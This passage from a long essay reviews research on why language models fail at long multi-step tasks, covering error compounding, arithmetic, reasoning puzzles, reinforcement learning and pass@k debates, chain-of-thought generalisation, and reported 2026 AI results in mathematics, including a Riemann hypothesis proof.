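and it approaches c / (c + ε) as n grows. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is far smaller than ε, since a model that simply carries on from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck. Success then dwindles to almost nothing. But a model that rereads and corrects its work can have a much larger c. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.09, the probability of success never falls below 90%, however long the task.

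Compounding also makes small improvements valuable. Without recovery, a model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to 693. So the argument explains why a given model fails at long tasks, but it doesn't set a limit for later models. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, which suggests that error rates have fallen, recovery has improved, or both.

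The assumption that errors are independent also fits newer models badly. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight repetitive tasks such as multiplication. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a transformer uses, build up over a long text until their total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token.

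Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r n^2)}$$

where a is accuracy and n is the length of the task. The table compares it with independent errors of 1% per step, using a value of r that makes the two agree at 100 steps:

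| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply. The formula matched the results for nearly every task and model. The clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, whose errors were erratic, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt specified one method, the formula fit again. A sudden drop in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual build-up of noise, even if the model follows the same method throughout.

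### Why the middle digits are hard

Multiplication is much harder for a model that has to answer without writing down any steps. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends on only one of the 16 one-digit products. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten of them, four from its own column and six that affect the carry.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch on such problems. With ordinary training, a two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. It quickly learned the digits at both ends of the answer, then got stuck because it never learned to combine all the partial products that the middle digits require.

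Two changes to the training each fixed this. In the first, the training examples initially included the written steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34, and the researchers removed a few more tokens of these steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer design then got every test answer right with no written steps. Bai and colleagues looked inside the model and found that the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer could retrieve them. The second change trained the model to predict the running sum for each column as well as the digit.

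Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, raised a six-layer model's accuracy from 1% to 89% with an even simpler change, putting a space between the digits. They suggest that the space gives the model a position it can use solely to work out the next digit. The model's activity at that position represented the carry as an angle. When they copied this activity from one problem into another with a different carry, the output digit changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases for one of the middle columns.

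| Study | Setup | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers, ordinary training | under 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 12 layers, ordinary training | under 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers, written steps gradually removed | 100% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers, running sum as an extra target | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, no spaces | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, spaces between digits | 89% |
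| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, model writes out its steps | 100% |

The 89% is the best of three runs (the others reached 80% and 78%), and the comparison without spaces was run only once. The 12-layer model's failure also doesn't show that size never helps, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion parameters leveled off at 95%.

These small models differ from ordinary language models in how they do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined the internals of pretrained language models and found no dedicated mechanism for carrying. According to Satariyan and colleagues, they found many narrow heuristics, each tied to a range of input numbers. In an invented example, 38 + 47, one heuristic might favor answers in the 80s and another answers ending in 5, which together give 85. Dziri and colleagues saw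 similar shortcuts in multiplication, where models often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. Satariyan and colleagues think the findings on pretrained and small models are compatible, because the pretrained models never trained in a format with a separate position for the carry.

### What the network can represent and what training finds

The two-layer network is large enough to represent a perfect solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure at four digits. Dziri and colleagues say that transformers can, in principle, express every task they studied. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so long enough calculations may still be out of its reach, but that limit isn't why these models failed.

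Writing out the steps makes the problem easier to learn, because each step is then a short calculation on numbers already on the page. Raju and Netrapalli also cite proofs that a chain of thought expands the set of problems a transformer can solve in principle. However, writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a method will extend to larger problems. The 100% scores in the table are for numbers of the same length as in training, and GPT-3 failed on larger sizes even after training on worked solutions.

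A model with a calculator only has to decide what to calculate, and a test of long multiplication is little evidence of whether it can do that.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple put similar questions to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

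- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
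- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both. Reasoning models reached zero at around seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), four checkers of each color (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

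The models' chains of thought also grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving skills for planning. They noticed that Claude nearly always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11-move River Crossing, and suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

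### The objections and Apple's reply

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's clearest point is that the study counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. This objection is correct, and the revised Apple paper leaves those cases out. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models were already failing at three pairs.

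Lawsen also argues that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model would write. In one replication, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could use. Shojaee and colleagues therefore dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. A tendency to keep answers short might explain why the chains of thought shrank, but it can't explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

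Others objected that a long answer gives random sampling more chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. Its performance still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. It solved practically none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling. This answers the objection, but a model that always chooses the most probable token can still make mistakes that compound.

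A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. A model that made one mistake every 40 moves would have less than an even chance of completing 31 moves, but Claude nearly always completed them. Its performance evidently got worse as the puzzle grew. That is closer to what accumulating noise would produce, and Raju and Netrapalli found a similar collapse in their version of the Tower of Hanoi. They shuffled the disk labels to make a memorized solution useless and gave the model an explicit rule for every move. But noise doesn't explain why Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks and got past move 100 with ten.

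In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and they nearly always succeeded. So they could state the solution but not carry out the steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and they compare using one to solving an integral with software in an exam meant to test understanding. The program shows that a model with a computer can solve the puzzle, but not that the model could have worked out the method.

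### Later models on the same puzzles

A month later, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. To keep the answers short, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. The result also fits poorly with the noise theory, because shorter texts should accumulate less noise. However, one bad answer still made the whole attempt fail, and a model that starts in the middle of the puzzle has to work out how far the procedure has got.

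On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles using a two-person boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues included only solvable ones. These included the three-pair puzzle, where the models Apple tested had failed. Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, in up to 200 moves. These long puzzles are easier than they sound because they can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, which has few valid solutions and no such routine. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the failure at three pairs was a weakness of particular models.

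The collapse persists in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%. They take the abrupt drop as a sign of brittle heuristics, reasoning that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But accumulating noise also produces an abrupt drop in a model that follows an algorithm, so the drop doesn't show whether these models use heuristics or an algorithm.

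Models do better on Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed at puzzles of this type. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro works out which blocks are in the way and deals with them in order. This reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan, with no sign of the shrinking effort that Apple reported. These models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the collapse points are probably higher now.

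### What a change of format shows

Models can fail to combine steps for several reasons, and each suggests a different remedy. If a model doesn't know the procedure, supplying it should help, but this made no difference in Apple's puzzles. If errors accumulate, making the relevant tokens easier to pick out should help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2 and every digit is labeled with its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. One failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a general ability, though it is a good reason not to rely on the model for that task in that format.

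A failure's disappearance means different things depending on whether the model was retrained. Flash had the same weights under both prompts, so it must already have been able to do better than its ordinary score suggested. The spaces between digits worked only in a model trained with them. That result shows what a transformer can learn, but it isn't evidence of a hidden ability in models trained without spaces.

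In both cases a person had to find the format that worked. The scaling inference requires a system general enough to find such a format without help, at least some of the time, and neither experiment tests whether models can do this. Reinforcement learning may teach models to look for better formats themselves, though researchers dispute how much it adds. But once developers find a good format, they can build it into every later model, as they did with written reasoning.

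Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* drew a much larger conclusion from the Apple study, calling the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach general intelligence "truly remote". The article acknowledges that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but says this is why people invented computers. Models can use computers too, so a fair comparison would allow tools to both or to neither. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without tools on newly generated problems, leaving out any whose solution would exceed a model's output limit. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17%, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano's by about 44%. The larger model depended much less on tools, but without them it still made mistakes that a short program would have avoided.

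## Reasoning models: new ability or better use of old ability

Reinforcement learning trains models to write out their reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether it also leads models to methods that were not in their training text. This matters for the scaling inference because some researchers, such as Larsen and colleagues, expect most of the remaining progress to come from this stage of training.

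### Rewarding correct answers

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, sampling tokens from its own probabilities. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version, each solution then gets a score called its advantage:

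$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to the same problem. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong solutions less probable. The model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

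*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes two basic weaknesses of this method. Every token in a solution gets the same score, so a pointless step in a correct solution is rewarded as much as the one that solved the problem. If all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, including their mistakes. In this stage the model writes the text itself, and training makes that text more probable only if the answer is right. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) points out that the checker ignores the reasoning, so the model can find its own way to the answer. The method also differs from training on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward there comes from a model of which responses people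 prefer. Copying therefore can't fully describe this stage. But the solutions start out as samples from the pretrained model, so training might only be selecting from what that model could already write.

### Success within k attempts

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

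$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (one that has had only pretraining) solves a problem once in 200 tries, and reinforcement learning raises that to once in two:

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

The trained model is a hundred times more likely than the base model to solve the problem on the first attempt, but with 1,000 attempts the two are almost equally likely to solve it. On the deflationary view, the base model could already solve the problem, and training only made it find the solution in fewer attempts.

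Training can also make a model worse at large k. On a test with two problems, the base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, for an average of 16%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to zero, the average rises to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

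### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in public models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

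They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had 30 problems. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of them at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

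Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training. They explain this by comparing language models with Go programs, which have surpassed people through reinforcement learning alone. A Go program chooses among at most 361 moves, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times in a row. Without pretraining to make plausible solutions more likely, it would almost never produce a right answer. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the pretrained model, because it can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

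The evidence that training reduces what a model can solve is less consistent. In a comparison of six versions of the training method, all six ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the easier MATH500 benchmark. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, raised scores at every k, so the limit doesn't come from the size of the network.

### Guessing at large k

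AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but would "solve" 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. A model that varies its answers more has more chances to guess correctly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, compared with 8.0 for its trained version.

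Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by reading some of the solutions. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The same was true for five out of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although it makes AIME scores at very large k hard to interpret.

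There is also no natural limit on k, because even random guessing would eventually succeed. A program that chose every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 1,000-token solution on average once in 10^5,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this point and reply that their base models succeed within a practical number of attempts. That standard is reasonable, but it means that the claim "the base model can already do this" always depends on how many attempts are allowed.

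### Single steps and long chains

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that better use of old abilities can produce new ones. They invented four small systems of rules. In one, letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25 and added, wrapping around after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. The base models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

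Their explanation is that improvements on individual steps compound over a chain, just as errors do in the account by Dziri and colleagues. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or 17%. The measured results support this, because the product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

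A defender of the deflationary view can answer that 0.24% isn't zero. A model with that success rate has about a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. For five-step tasks, then, the two sides disagree mainly about how many attempts to allow. The reply gets weaker as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 29 billion attempts, so nobody could have used the ability before training, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time.

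Wang and colleagues found that, despite this improvement, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had done well before, because training maximizes the average reward, which can rise even when a particular skill gets worse.

### Worked solutions at the boundary

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around the problem that a model learns nothing when all its attempts fail. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how long the first success took. They then picked ten problems the model rarely solved and ten it just failed to solve, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20. After that, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times with each of five models.

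Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, 226 became solvable. Total failures fell only to 350 because, in 38 other cases, a problem that the base model had solved went unsolved afterward. Luck probably explains some of the changes in both directions.

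The new ability didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, since the teacher supplied some of it. But if a few dozen worked solutions can move the boundary this far, the boundary isn't much of an obstacle for a company that can pay experts to write them. The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also covers widely varying results. The training raised one Qwen model from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 at k = 256, and lowered a Llama model from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. Whether it widens or narrows what a model can solve seems to depend on the model and the problems.

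### About 250 choices in a solution

Zhang and colleagues asked which of a trained model's token choices produce its improvement. Reinforcement learning had raised the first-attempt score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained around 250 inserted tokens.

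| Change to the base model | First-attempt score |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start every solution with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Also use its own top token where the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's token there instead | 18.4% |
| Force the word "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the word in at fixed places cut the score by more than half. The benefit depended on pausing in the right place. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

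These experiments also tested a simple version of the deflationary view, that training only makes the base model's most probable solutions more probable. If so, sampling that strongly favors those solutions should produce the same effect without training. On the easier MATH-500 problems, such sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training in three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement.

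At k = 256 the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written. Their results suggest that the trained model's choices are more useful than its pass@256 score indicates, because that score partly reflects a loss of variety.

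Evidence from inside the network suggests the same thing. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) tracked attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Training on written solutions brought many new heads into use, whereas GRPO changed only a few. They infer that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. However, particular heads are only loosely linked to ability. When the researchers switched off the heads they had identified with reasoning in one distilled model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 40% to 53%.

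### Whether latent ability counts

A base model that solves a problem once in 200 tries is useful if someone has an easy way to recognize the right answer. With a proof checker or good software tests, they can run the model until an answer passes, and reinforcement learning mainly saves them money. Without a checker, they can't tell which of the 200 answers to trust. In some tasks, failed attempts also have consequences. An intruder who fails 199 times to break into a network will probably set off an alarm. For such work, a model that succeeds on the first attempt has an ability that a model needing 200 attempts lacks.

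However, the training needs answers that a program can check. These experiments tested models on mathematics, programming and invented rule systems, so they don't show how far the improvement carries over to work that is hard to grade.

The claim that an ability was latent is also less reassuring than it seems. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, then base models are more capable than their scores suggest, which supports the ability premise. The claim does cast doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning can keep adding ability without better pretrained models. But even if the claim is right, there is plenty of room for improvement. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the trained model solved 28% of new problems on the first attempt, and the base model solved 69% within 256 attempts, so training could more than double first-attempt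 accuracy before reaching the supposed limit.

The limit may not hold for the strongest systems. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they restrict their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that larger-scale training, or letting a model act in an environment and learn from the feedback over many turns, might overcome the limit. The leading companies generally don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

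### Chain of thought on invented letter tasks

A separate doubt concerns the models' written reasoning. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The two main operations were moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. A typical task applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

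They then changed the task, the length or the format:

| Test | Fully correct working and answer |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| Combination that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Strings of 3 or 5 letters after training on 4 | 0% |

One model had trained only on shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and then moving the first letter to the end. When asked to shift HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again, it got the first step right (UHFC) but then moved the first letter to the end instead of shifting again, answering HFCU. Other models gave right answers with wrong working. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order could answer every question about the other correctly while writing the steps in the order it knew. Models trained on tasks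 with two operations failed on tasks with one or three, and inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also lowered accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. Their supporting theorem only puts an upper limit on a model's error when the test data differs from the training data, so it doesn't show that the error has to be large.

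The experiments are convincing about these models, but the models' training was narrow. Two operations make only four possible pairs, and the models trained on at most three of them. A model that has only seen strings of four letters also has no evidence that length can vary. In the experiments on simple functions described earlier, transformers switched to a general solution once their training tasks were diverse enough. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of an unseen combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, the models learned it quickly. They call such repairs a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. That is fair, but the success of such a small addition also suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

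### Whether the failures carry over to large models

Size alone didn't help the models that Zhao and colleagues trained, which ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and all failed in the same way. The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter tasks. On a new combination of familiar operations, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 8.5% and Qwen3 with 14 billion scored 0.01%. Both scored 100% on tasks with two operations and almost nothing on tasks with one or three. Replacing or disturbing 5% of the tokens cut their scores to 32% and 10%.

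This is better evidence than the small models provide, but the training was unusual. The pretrained models were trained by imitation for 24,000 steps on a very narrow set of tasks, in an unfamiliar notation. That may have trained them to treat every question as having exactly two operations. The test also gave them no chance to check a step or try again, which reasoning models do.

Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the type of training matters. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on single operations only, their pretrained models solved some chains of up to five operations. So written reasoning doesn't always fail at unfamiliar lengths. One possible explanation is that these models had learned to follow a sequence of steps in pretraining, and that brief reinforcement learning left this ability intact while long imitation of one pattern overwrote it. The changes Park and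 colleagues saw inside the network fit this explanation, but the two experiments also differ in their tasks and models. A direct test would train the same pretrained model on the same letter tasks by both methods.

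## Results that were in no training set

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, but it isn't always obvious whether somebody had. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to unsolved problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had in fact found the solutions in published papers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash.

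In February 2026, a test called First Proof used problems that had never been online, so that AI could not have seen them in training. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI a week to solve them. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that OpenAI solved five.

### The record in 2026

Larger results followed within months:

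| Month | Developer | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | Counterexample |
| August | OpenAI | Ten problems, each open for at least a decade | Solutions to all ten |
| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 problems | 722 papers in 372 groups |
| November | Anthropic | The Riemann hypothesis | Proof |
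| November | OpenAI | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Disproof |
| November | OpenAI | Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm | An algorithm |

According to eWeek, the May result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for mathematics. The August solutions came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* puts the cost of generating all ten solutions at about $2,000.

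The October release is the most informative about success rates, because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the figures in the table. If each group of papers answers roughly one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems tried. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

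The Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three, which is also its diameter. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether the diameter is always below some polynomial in the number of faces and the number of dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any such polynomial.

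Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the result "remarkably strong" but of limited practical relevance, since the smallest of these polytopes has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Researchers had been divided on whether the conjecture was true. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration on it in 2010 and another on the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem, and OpenAI released solutions to both on the same day.

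Linear programming means optimizing some quantity under linear constraints, such as finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The efficient methods already known could need more arithmetic steps when the prices and nutrient amounts had more digits, but the number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

### Old and new parts of the Riemann proof

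Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, after months of work with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument. It works with weighted sums over primes, of which this is the simplest:

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

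Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the smooth growth of the sum, so G measures the irregularity of the primes. Every relevant zero of Riemann's zeta function adds a wave to G whose height grows like y^β, where β is the real part of the zero. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, β is always ½, and for y = 1,000,000 the sum should be within about 46 of 12,238,297.

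The proof has three steps:

1. Certain positive combinations of such sums stay below a ceiling of roughly √x over long stretches of numbers, however far out one looks.
2. A zero with β above ½ would produce a wave that grows faster than √x and breaks through the ceiling. No lower limit is needed, because every wave goes up as well as down.
3. The zeros are symmetric about ½, so if none lie above it, none lie below it.

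The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and the symmetry is in Riemann's paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, deduces the hypothesis from the ceiling and two further estimates, which follow from published theorems. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a shorter derivation of the same kind. Both rely on the computer-checked proof for the hard arithmetic behind the first step.

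Alpöge says the first step descends from a method Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count the solutions of equations in modular arithmetic. Suppose a polynomial of degree 100 is zero at every solution, and each zero counts ten times, as the zero of x^10 does. The polynomial has at most 100 zeros counted this way, so there are at most ten solutions. Checking for repeated zeros normally involves derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof gets a substitute from theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. It chains about √x of them, or about 1,000 when x is a million.

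The individual tools were therefore known, and the best candidate for a new idea is this use of a chain that gets longer as x grows. Alpöge says he found the simpler setting to imitate and guided the work toward the right analogy, and Claude proposed the length of the chain. So the proof is clearer evidence about what a model can do with an expert than about what it can do alone.

The proof is certain. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, after several independent programs had checked it, and looked forward to explanations of its "new ideas" (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It ran to 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude,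 posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Mathematicians are still working out why the first step is true, so their view of which ideas are new may change.

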